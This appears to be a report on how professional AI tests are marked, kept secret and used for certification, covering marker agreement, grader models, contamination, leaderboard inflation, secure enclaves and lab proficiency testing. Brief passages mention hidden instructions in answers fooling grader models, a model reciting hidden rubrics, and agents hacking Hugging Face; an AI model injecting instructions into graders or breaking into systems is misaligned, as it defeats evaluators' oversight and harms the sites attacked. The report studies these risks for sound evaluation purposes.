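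Engineering firms may already have some of the missing data. North Carolina's board tells engineers to keep detailed records of what they put into AI tools, what came out and how they checked it, as proof of responsible charge. The board's guidelines do not ask firms to share these records, but if firms pooled them, as hospitals do in the American College of Radiology's registry, they could compare error rates across tools and types of work.

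## How far do experts agree on the marks?

Test scores in medicine, law and finance depend more on the markers' opinions than scores in engineering do. If an equally qualified panel would have given quite different marks, a developer with a low score can fairly blame the choice of panel, and a hospital has little reason to trust a high score. Experts who don't agree can hardly claim to be applying their profession's standard, though agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

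### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers to which two markers give the same mark. It can overstate how well they agree, because two markers who pass most answers will often match by chance.

Suppose two doctors mark the same 100 answers:

| | Doctor B passes | Doctor B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A passes | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor A fails | 10 | 10 |

Each doctor passes 80 answers, and they agree on 80. If each had passed 80% at random without reading anything, they would both have passed 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both failed 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

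kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each doctor had passed only half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly every answer passes. Two doctors who each pass 95 answers out of 100 and agree on 92 have a kappa of only about 0.16.

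Doctors disagreed about diagnoses long before they began marking AI. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% on borderline abnormalities. It also cites field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28, on a scale where 0.60 to 0.79 was very good and anything below 0.20 was unacceptable.

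### How far doctors agree about AI answers

OpenAI had some of the HealthBench physicians check whether AI answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each combination of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. Since physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, the formula above gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

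Removing harsh or lenient markers would barely reduce disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. They attribute 81.8% of the variation to the individual case, but that figure includes the difference between answers that met the criterion and answers that didn't, so it isn't a measure of disagreement.

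Missing information made a clearer difference. If a question was ambiguous or lacked context, the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high as for a question with no uncertainty. If the medicine itself was unsettled, the odds were no higher than normal. Test writers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding details such as the patient's age and current medicines, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A question that supplies every fact also can't test whether an AI system asks for the ones it needs.

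Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement among the physicians who rated possible actions for NOHARM, but they measured agreement differently. They counted three physicians as agreeing if their scores on the nine-point scale fell within a three-point range, such as 7, 8 and 9. Agreement was 84% by a stricter standard, which required at least two physicians to give the same score and the third to be no more than a point away.

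Both figures cover only actions that the panel judged appropriate or inappropriate, not the uncertain ones, where doctors are more likely to disagree. The researchers had also rejected a case if any of its specialist reviewers didn't approve it, which probably removed some of the most contentious cases.

The remaining disagreement affects NOHARM's results because an error counts as severe only if the raters unanimously call it severe. Under a majority vote, the systems' severe-error rates would have been the same or higher.

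Agreement was much lower in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026). The study tested a tool with ten headings, including accuracy, safety and empathy. Fifteen clinicians rated 250 items on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The items included answers to health questions from Reddit, medical images and videos, and letters from cancer specialists to family doctors.

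Two clinicians rating the same item gave exactly the same mark 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the type of material. Much of the disagreement was in strength of opinion. When the researchers combined "agree" with "strongly agree" and did the same for the negative marks, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. At the low end, clinicians still reached opposite conclusions, or disagreed about whether the heading applied, in about 40% of comparisons.

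The instructions may explain some of this. Clinicians had to imagine an expert's answer first and judge the item against it. Eight of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" of doing so. Two clinicians who imagined different answers could easily give different marks. All 15 belonged to the study team and received an introduction to the tool, so outsiders might agree even less.

### Agreeing on the rubric

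Experts can agree on what a good answer should contain and still disagree about whether a particular answer contains it. For PRBench, Scale AI's legal and financial test, experts who had not written the tasks reviewed each criterion and judged 93.9% of them accurate, well made and relevant. Akyürek and colleagues also had two experts mark answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. The experts' agreement on whether the answers met the criteria had a kappa of 0.589.

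The first figure measures agreement on the rubric and the second measures agreement on the marking, so 93.9% doesn't show that the scores are 93.9% reliable. In the case of the tenant who asked whether her landlord could evict her on ten days' notice, two lawyers may both think a good reply should explain how to contest the eviction in court. But if the reply says only that she "can file a response with the court", one may count that as an explanation and the other may not.

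The 93.9% may also be somewhat too high, because a reviewer going through a finished list one criterion at a time may not notice missing criteria. The check didn't cover the weights either.

Lawyers may find it easier to compare two answers than to score each one against a rubric. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment called JudgmentBench, in which practising attorneys marked answers written at three levels of quality. When they compared answers in pairs, they recovered the intended order almost perfectly. Their rubric scores barely recovered it, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

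The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of comparing answers, because its better answers were better in every respect. In real use, one answer may cover the deadline well while another covers the remedy well.

### Checking the grader models

To check a grader model, a test's makers have experts and the model mark the same sample of answers, then compare the results. The usual target is the level of agreement between two experts. In PRBench, experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Agreement with the same experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Scale AI chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

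Raw agreement can overstate a grader's reliability, just as it can a doctor's. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, reports that its grader agreed with three legal experts 79.36% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.589. The two doctors in the example above had almost the same raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.38. The kappas differ because the agreement expected by chance was about 50% for the legal grader and 68% for the doctors.

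Other test makers rely on correlation, which measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. For *PLawBench* (2026), three legal experts graded at least 10% of the questions in each area of law, and the model whose marks correlated best with theirs became the grader. This method works for ranking AI systems but not for deciding whether one has passed, because a grader that gave every answer 20 points too few would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

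Graders make lopsided errors of this kind. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests AI on questions about statutes, found that its grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. The grader wrongly failed 10.8% of answers, often because they were right but not specific enough, and wrongly passed only 0.9%. As a result, GPT-4o scored about 62% with the grader and 72% with the human raters. A buyer who relied on the grader and required a score of 70% would have rejected a model that met that mark with the human raters.

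Using several models as graders can help. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, uses three from different developers. It cites research on German exam scripts in which pooling three models' marks raised agreement with the experts by up to 0.15 over the best single model, measured on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Pooling won't remove a fault that all the models share. Chen and colleagues list several faults in model graders, including favouring their own answers and changing the mark when the criteria appear in a different order.

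A grader can also be tricked by instructions hidden in the answer. *SoK* cites tests in which, on average, 56.9% of these attacks succeeded. A high kappa on answers without such instructions does not protect against them.

### Do experts need to write the criteria?

A developer could save more of the experts' time by having an AI model write the rubric as well. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* by asking grader models to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. A typical accuracy was 57.8% when the models used criteria they had written themselves, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 84.9% when they used criteria written by people.

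Accuracy rose by an average of 27 percentage points, or about 47% in relative terms, though Chen and colleagues describe this as an average improvement of 27%.

The result may not carry over to professional advice. The questions covered general chat, coding, science, following instructions and safety, not medicine or law. Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs of answers that would mislead a careless grader, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Even with the human criteria, the graders chose the wrong answer about 15% of the time.

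The gap has since almost closed on this test. *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026) describes a method for generating criteria that cut one grader's shortfall from 24.1 points to 0.3. Human criteria were still clearly better only on safety, with 92.5% accuracy against 83.8% for the generated criteria, because they better captured rare but serious distinctions, such as when a model should refuse to help. These distinctions matter a lot in medicine, so experts probably still have something to add there.

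A poor rubric written by a model can make grading less accurate than using no rubric. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with such a rubric.

### Who counts as an expert?

Agreement also depends on who does the marking. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people marked AI answers about health. In 51 of them, all the markers were clinicians from a single specialty. In at least 22, only one or two people marked the answers, and agreement between markers can't be measured when there is only one.

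Doctors from one specialty may agree because they trained the same way. Five surgeons might all approve advice to operate, while a physiotherapist and a family doctor would first recommend six weeks of exercise. Adding those two to the panel would lower the kappa but might make the test fairer to patients.

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in NOHARM by giving each case to specialists from different institutions whenever they could. They acknowledge that the ratings still reflect how doctors practise at academic medical centres. A scan that is routine at a teaching hospital may be a four-hour drive away for a rural patient, so a sensible rural doctor might not order it.

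Some tasks may call for a different kind of expert. Yang and colleagues found studies in which clinicians judged whether patients would understand an answer or find it empathetic, which patients could have judged for themselves. Sometimes the marker needs no professional qualification. For *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers had the official answer and the relevant legal documents, so they only had to check the AI's answer against them, and they reached a kappa of 0.88.

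A company that picks the panel can influence the result even if the marking is blind. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025) compares GPT-4o with medical models from the company John Snow Labs. Doctors who didn't know which model had written each answer preferred the company's smaller model "45% to 92% more often" for accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness. Researchers at the company assembled the panel and chose the tasks and the qualities to mark. The doctors may have judged honestly and well, but another panel asked to mark completeness instead of conciseness might have preferred GPT-4o.

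### When the answer key is wrong

All these checks treat the expert as the standard, which is a problem when the AI system is right and the expert is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems that physicists contributed, with answers a program can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several of them wrong. The researchers consulted the physicists who had set those problems, and subtle errors turned up in the original solutions. Astra's answers matched the physicists' corrected solutions in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

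The researchers also changed the answer key for two problems that hadn't fully specified their conventions, so that it accepted each convention the AI systems had chosen. Even Astra's one remaining failure is debatable, because the intended solution involved some play on the question's wording.

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as AI systems improve. If the key is wrong on four of 100 questions, a system that really answers 60 correctly loses only two or three points. A system that really answers 98 correctly, including those four, scores 94, and four of its six recorded errors are the test writers' mistakes. A weaker system that gave the same wrong answers as the key could score higher.

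The physicists could settle the matter by working through the problem again, but doctors often can't. If three specialists rate a drug as inappropriate, a test based on their ratings will penalise an AI system for recommending it, even if the system is relying on a newer trial that they haven't read. Epstein could correct the *AusClinBench* key on rheumatic fever because there was a published guideline to compare it with.

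One remedy is to have another expert decide disputed marks. That expert should see the AI's reasons and sources as well as its answer, since an expert who checks only against the answer key will repeat the key's errors. *GPBam*'s instructions allow graders to give credit to an answer that departs from the official solution if it is legally sound. But the grader must know enough law to recognise a sound argument that the examiner didn't think of.

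Outcome data can sometimes show who was right. A later biopsy may confirm a diagnosis that the panel rejected, and repayment records show whether a bank's model predicted defaults correctly. Treatment is harder to judge this way. If a patient recovers on the drug the specialists chose, nobody knows how the patient would have done on the one the AI recommended.

Test makers could also let developers appeal marks. Experts who hadn't written the key would review the disputed answer without knowing which system produced it, and if the key was wrong, the custodian would correct it and rescore every system. Developers would appeal only against marks that hurt them, so appeals alone would push scores up. To balance this, the reviewers would also need to recheck a random sample of answers marked correct. The developer would also have to see the question and the official answer to argue its case,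 so the custodian could no longer treat that item as private.

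## Does test data have to be secret, and can it be kept so?

A custodian who shows a developer one disputed question can write another to replace it. Publishing a whole test is harder to undo because copies spread to websites, research papers and code collections, and developers gather training data from the same places. This can cause contamination even if nobody cheats, since a company that collects billions of web pages may pick up a test without noticing.

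### How public questions get into training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) shows how much of a test a model can memorize. The researchers gave four publicly available models a few solved examples from a test and one new question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test that weren't in the prompt, in order and with the answers, even copying a spelling mistake. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval (a programming test), 85% of OpenBookQA (a school science test) and 35% of GPQA (a set of science questions written by experts). DeepSeek's comparable model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and nothing from the other two.

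The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because the model could probably have answered some of those questions without seeing them first. It may also miss some contamination, since a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

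Marking criteria can leak too. The same researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions for a harmony exercise in the style of Bach. It included a permitted range for each voice, although those ranges appeared only in the hidden marking program. While solving tasks normally, it stated such hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and an earlier model, Kimi K3, did so on 1 of 63. A model that had learned a medical rubric this way could mention everything that earns points without recognising why the patient needs it.

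The effect of leaked test questions on a model's scores depends on how often they appear in its training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a maths test. Up to ten copies made little difference, but around 100 copies raised scores to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and commercial models are far larger than those in the experiment.

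Copies of a test may do more damage when they appear late in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average score of 53.3% after a final round of training that included three copies of six tests, compared with 42.5% after a similar amount of training without the tests.

Custodians can check for memorisation by rewording questions. If a system does much better on the published wording than on a private version of the same question, it has probably memorised the original. This comparison is only reliable if the two versions are equally hard.

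### How repeated attempts inflate a score

A developer can also get a misleading score on questions its models have never seen. Suppose a private test has 500 questions, and a system would answer 80% of all such questions correctly. Its score on any particular 500 will vary by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

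Now suppose the developer submits 20 equally good versions and announces only the best result. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, or about 3.3 points. The developer can advertise 83.3% for a system that is right 80% of the time. That score would usually beat a single entry from a competitor whose system is right 82% of the time.

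The errors probably won't be fully independent, because versions from one developer tend to fail on the same questions. With a correlation of 0.75 between their chance errors, the expected excess halves to about 1.7 points. But the excess is larger on small tests, and tests written by experts are often small. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4 points, and the best of 20 independent versions would score about 7.5 points too high.

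Developers do test many versions. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4. The researchers also entered two identical copies of another model to see how much scores could differ by chance. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

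LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only its best entry is taking advantage of this noise. LMArena's better defence is its estimate that 50 private tests would inflate a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the excess would disappear as new votes came in. Some of the critics worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

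Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several anonymous versions of a model, but a score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. A fixed set of 500 questions gets no new votes, so its custodian would have to retest the winner on new questions, limit the number of entries or publish every result. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to stop developers from withdrawing scores. The same rule would have prevented some of the blanks in Vals AI's legal results, though some vendors might then have refused to enter.

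### Private questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, answer keys and scoring rules. The design is the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For example, a bar association could publish that its test had 200 questions on eviction, who wrote them, which states they covered and how closely the markers agreed, without revealing any of the questions.

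Rubrics don't fit neatly into this division, because Truong and colleagues class scoring rules as content but also list scoring criteria among the things to make public. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general rules and withhold the rubric for each question, which would give away the answer. If lawyers know that an answer loses 10 points for an invented citation, they can interpret the score better, and developers learn only that they should prevent invented citations.

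Besides NIST's face recognition tests, they compare four examples:

| Test | Questions | Design | Main weakness for testing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admission exam | Private | Public, with studies of how well scores predict college grades | Its security relies on candidates' limited memory |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Private | Partly public | Outsiders can't reproduce the results, and Scale also sells training data |
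| HELM, Stanford's general AI benchmark | Almost all public | Public | Developers can train on the questions |
| Chatbot Arena | Supplied by users and always changing | Largely public | Developers can tune models to the voting system, and some have had more access than others |

The SAT comes closest to what they want, although HELM's openness has the advantage that anyone can look for mistakes.

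They also make an economic argument for secrecy. A developer who knows what a test covers can gain points most cheaply by training for those subjects and neglecting others. If the developer doesn't know, broad improvement is a safer bet. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, turn this into a mathematical model in which a tester draws a task at random from a private collection. The developer then builds whatever model it expects to score best, given its beliefs about what might come up. They prove that

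shortfall ≤ 4 × B × D

The shortfall is how much less useful the resulting model is than the best one the developer could have built. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. D measures how far the developer's beliefs are from what users need, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If 40% of clients' questions concern housing and 60% concern employment, but the developer expects half of each, D is 0.1. Even with a guess this close, if scores range from 0 to 1, the formula guarantees only that the shortfall is at most 0.4.

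The argument assumes that the tester wants what is best for society, and that the developer tries to maximise its expected score, knows what users need and expects the test to reflect those needs. A developer who is sure that a medical test will resemble the US licensing exam has no reason to prepare for patients in rural Kenya, however secret the questions are. Secrecy also becomes less effective as each round of testing reveals more about the tester's habits, so the tester has to keep adding neglected subjects.

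The evidence for the model comes from simulations based on 48 AI systems' answers to a public test, and nobody has yet checked it against how developers behave. The paper acknowledges that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and that new material takes time to add. HELM, for example, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### Why AI tests leak more easily than exams

To test a commercial AI model in the usual way, the custodian has to send every question to the developer's servers as readable text. One run of a 500-question test therefore gives the developer all 500 questions, whereas a candidate who leaves an engineering exam may remember a few. The private hospital questions that helped answer the contamination complaint in the *Nature Medicine* dispute may be less private the next time someone uses them.

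The custodian keeps the answer keys, but this only partly protects the test. A developer could pay its own experts to answer the questions, or have a stronger model answer them. It could also contaminate its next model by accident if its engineers train on old customer logs without realising that they contain a test.

### Ways to protect the questions

The cheapest way to protect test data is by contract. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate software through its screens, lets a company running a model use the private material only for the requested test. The company may not train on the material or have staff inspect it, and it may keep only the temporary logs it needs to run the service. If it can't guarantee this, the private test should not go ahead. But the custodian can't see whether the company keeps its promise. Refusing to test also leaves buyers without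 a score, which may benefit the maker of a poor product.

Alternatively, the custodian can run the model on its own machines. This works for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Leading developers guard the weights of their best models closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside tester received such weights to protect a benchmark. Many professional products would be even harder to hand over. A legal research tool, for example, is of little use without its database of cases. A custodian such as a medical college would also need suitable computers and people to run them.

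Trask and colleagues tested a third arrangement, a secure enclave, in which the model and the questions meet on a machine that is designed to keep each side's material hidden from the other. It works roughly like this:

1. One side rents a machine whose processors encrypt everything in memory.
2. The machine produces a signed fingerprint of its software, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
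3. The developer uploads the model and the custodian uploads the questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side approves the code that will run. Either may hide parts of its own code if the machine can confirm that those parts use only permitted operations, which can't send data out.
5. The machine runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In the pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unused questions from AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, graded the answers. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. The researchers found that legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle.

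AVERI still had to trust Google more than the design should require. Google made the model, supplied the cloud service, helped verify the fingerprint and used some proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect. Many of the paper's authors also work for Google. A rival company's cloud would give a custodian better protection. Both sides also had to trust the chipmakers. The pilot used a fairly small model on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many machines working together.

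MLCommons has used a similar system to test encrypted medical imaging models, so the approach could suit hospitals that can't release patients' scans.

Any of these protections can fail, so custodians also need to replace questions regularly. At 10 to 20 hours of expert time per task, replacing 20 of ProfBench's 80 tasks every year would take 200 to 400 hours, not including review by others.

Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, since the new questions may be easier. Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions, known as anchor items. Suppose AI systems average 75% this year on both the anchors and the other questions. Next year's systems average 80% on the anchors and 86% on the new questions. The systems seem to have improved by 5 points, so the new questions are probably about 6 points easier, and the custodian can adjust for that.

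However, the anchors could leak each time they are reused. If they did, and next year's systems scored 86% on them as well, the custodian would wrongly conclude that the new questions were no easier and report an 11-point improvement. To check whether the new questions are easier, the custodian can keep an old model on its own machines and run it on both versions of the test. Unlike a student, the model learns nothing from the first sitting, so a large difference between its two scores must come from the questions.

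### Two custody failures

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of unpublished maths problems written by expert mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch needed the company's permission to say so and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. This had become a public controversy by January 2025, when *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) was published.

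Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch was withholding. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch acknowledged that its contract would have allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

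The protection against training on the problems was a "verbal agreement", Epoch said in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the withheld set. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. A developer can reasonably pay for a test to use in-house, but readers of a public score need to know whether the developer has the answers.

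Data firms can also lose material to thieves. Mercor confirmed a security breach in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that clients' datasets may have been exposed, though Mercor had not confirmed this. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

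Contractors' personal information was affected too. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class-action lawsuits. There is no public confirmation that the thieves obtained any test questions or answer keys. But Mercor holds the 400 private cases behind its APEX scores, so users of that test have good reason to ask whether those cases were taken.

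AI agents can also carry out break-ins. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), a report by the independent evaluator METR, examines an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets.

### The case against secrecy

Mistakes can survive for a long time in a test that few people can read. Epoch AI had rechecked a random sample of FrontierMath problems and estimated that about one in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A private medical test might contain just as many errors, and they would be harder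 to settle than mistakes in maths.

Epoch found the errors without publishing the problems, so secret tests can be corrected, but this depends on the custodian's willingness to look for mistakes. A custodian can pay outside experts to search under a confidentiality agreement, and Epoch has offered rewards to people who find errors.

Outsiders also can't check a secret test for bias. A dermatology test might include hardly any patients with dark skin, and a legal test might favour the style of one vendor's product. Publishing the number of questions on each subject and group would help, provided the numbers are accurate. Releasing retired questions would let outsiders check for themselves, at least for past years. If the custodian releases only a sample, it should choose it at random, because otherwise it could hide the worst questions.

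The public must also trust the custodian to treat every developer alike, which is hard if some developers are its customers, as at Scale AI. Disclosing payments and access before the first score appears would at least let readers judge the conflict of interest. Withholding some answers from everyone outside the custodian, including the sponsor, gives stronger protection.

Supporters of full openness would publish everything and keep adding new questions to counter contamination. This suits tests that developers use to find faults, because anyone can examine a failure and suggest a fix. It works less well for scores that hospitals use to choose a product, because new expert questions are expensive and hospitals need to know how the product performs on new patients. Secrecy seems worth its drawbacks there, as long as the custodian publishes the test's design and releases old questions.

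A few tests need no secret answers because nobody knows the answers yet. Epoch AI has built one from 68 mathematical problems posed as open questions, and it uses the proof-checking language Lean to verify any solution. Epoch AI warns that later models may train on solutions once someone publishes them, so this protection is temporary. A bank could do something similar by asking AI systems which of its current borrowers will default next year. Most medical and legal tests depend on answers that experts write in advance, which the custodian must protect.

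## When does a test result amount to credible certification?

Even if a custodian keeps a test secret and marks it fairly, a hospital still has to decide whether the score is good enough to use the product with patients. A certifier makes that decision once for many buyers. Certification is usually one of the last safeguards to mature in a field, after standards and methods of assessment. CDEI, a UK government unit, consistently found this pattern when it spoke to experts in sectors such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices for *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023).

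### What a credible certificate needs

A certificate has to name a use specific enough to test, such as correctly renewing blood-pressure prescriptions for adults who have taken the same drug for a year. "Safe for medicine" is too broad to test. If the system takes actions as well as answering questions, the test has to cover the steps it takes. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, call for tests of reasoning, safe process and careful use of resources, because an agent could reach the right diagnosis after ordering five needless scans.

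The test also has to be independent of the seller. The seller can pay for it, but shouldn't choose the cases, pick the markers or be able to withdraw a bad result, as LexisNexis did after Vals AI had written its first legal report.

The pass mark should reflect the harm that errors can cause. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues note in *Beyond Benchmarks* that GPT-4 reached a passing score on Japan's medical licensing exams, but that language models sometimes chose options doctors must avoid. An average score can hide such answers, so a certifier needs a separate limit on severe errors. The right limit depends partly on how often the existing service makes them. If doctors made a severe error in one renewal out of 500, a limit of one in 1,000 would protect patients better than the existing service, while a limit of one in 100 would allow a system that is less safe.

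A certificate should apply to only one version of a system, and any change that could alter the system's advice should require a new test. A seller whose system fails must also face a consequence, such as losing the right to sell the product or receive payment for it, because otherwise the company could carry on as before.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a system makes no severe errors in 100 cases. If its true rate of severe error is p, the chance of a clean run of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

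upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

A perfect result on 100 cases rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. A system that endangers one patient in 34 would still have a 5% chance of a perfect result.

The table also shows the cost of marking, assuming for illustration that three experts each spend 15 minutes on a case at $200 an hour. At the advertised rate of $400 an hour for lawyers, marking would cost twice as much. None of the figures include the cost of writing the cases.

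| Cases with no severe error | 95% upper bound | Cost of marking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | $15,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | $45,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | $150,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | $450,000 |

Showing that severe errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean cases and 2,250 hours of expert time.

Even a good system would often fail this test. One with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. If the certifier allowed one error, it would need about 4,750 cases to support the same claim, at a cost of about $710,000, and the system would still have only a 31% chance of passing.

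The cases also have to be independent. NOHARM's 1,000 variants come from 100 cases, and a system that gets one version of a case wrong will probably get other versions wrong too. If a system makes no errors on the test's ten cases in one specialty, the upper bound on its error rate in that specialty is 26%.

Severe errors can still go undetected when a grader model screens the answers. Suppose the model clears 2,900 of 3,000 answers, and experts recheck 300 of the cleared answers and find nothing wrong. Up to 1% of the 2,900 could still contain a severe error, ten times the permitted rate.

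One test of an AI model can cover every hospital that uses it, whereas thousands of doctors would each need their own test. Split among 1,000 hospitals, the $450,000 cost of marking is $450 each. If the developer updated its model four times a year and fully retested it each time, marking would cost $1.8 million a year. A large AI company could easily afford that, but few professional societies could.

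### How the United States tests medical laboratories

US law already has a testing system that meets most of these conditions. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, a laboratory that does more than the simplest tests must regularly undergo proficiency testing, in which it analyses samples whose correct results it doesn't know.

The laboratory can't choose just anyone to test it. According to e-CFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs for Nonwaived Testing*, a programme must come from a private non-profit organisation, a federal or state agency, or a body acting for a state. The College of American Pathologists, a professional society, runs one of the largest. A round works like this:

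1. The programme sends the laboratory samples, usually five for each substance or test. An appeals decision from the Department of Health and Human Services describes three rounds a year.
2. The laboratory analyses them in the same way as patients' specimens, as CDC's *Regulations and Interpretive Guidelines for Laboratories and Laboratory Services* requires, and reports its results by a deadline.
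3. The programme compares each result with a target, often the average from laboratories using the same method. If the target for blood glucose is 100 milligrams per decilitre, anything from 92 to 108 passes.
4. The laboratory usually needs four acceptable results out of five. For blood groups it needs all five, because giving a patient the wrong blood can be fatal.
5. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, regulators can order retraining, stop it from doing that test or cut off federal payment for it.

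To prevent cheating, laboratories may not discuss the samples with each other before the deadline, even if they belong to the same company, and may not send them elsewhere for analysis. If a laboratory deliberately sends samples out, federal regulators may revoke its certificate for at least a year, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule. New York State's Wadsworth Center warns that the director can also be banned from running a laboratory for two years, and the owner from owning one.

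These penalties can reach honest laboratories. The Dark Report (2012), a trade publication, describes how Ohio State University's medical centre faced losing its certificate and its Medicare payments after it reported that it had inadvertently referred samples. An older version of the rule, *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, required revocation for intentional referral. Congress gave regulators more discretion in late 2012, and under the current rule they may revoke a certificate but don't have to. A certifier of AI would need similar discretion, because companies won't report their own mistakes if doing so could close them down.

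AI vendors could cheat in much the same way. A vendor that recognised the test questions could send them to a doctor, or to a stronger and more expensive model than its customers get. The tester could make this harder by using an ordinary customer account and spreading the questions over several weeks.

Proficiency testing has limits as a model, though. A laboratory that gets 20% of samples wrong still has a 74% chance of passing any one round. The system catches poor laboratories through repeated rounds, supported by inspections and daily quality checks. The system can't show that errors are rarer than one in 1,000.

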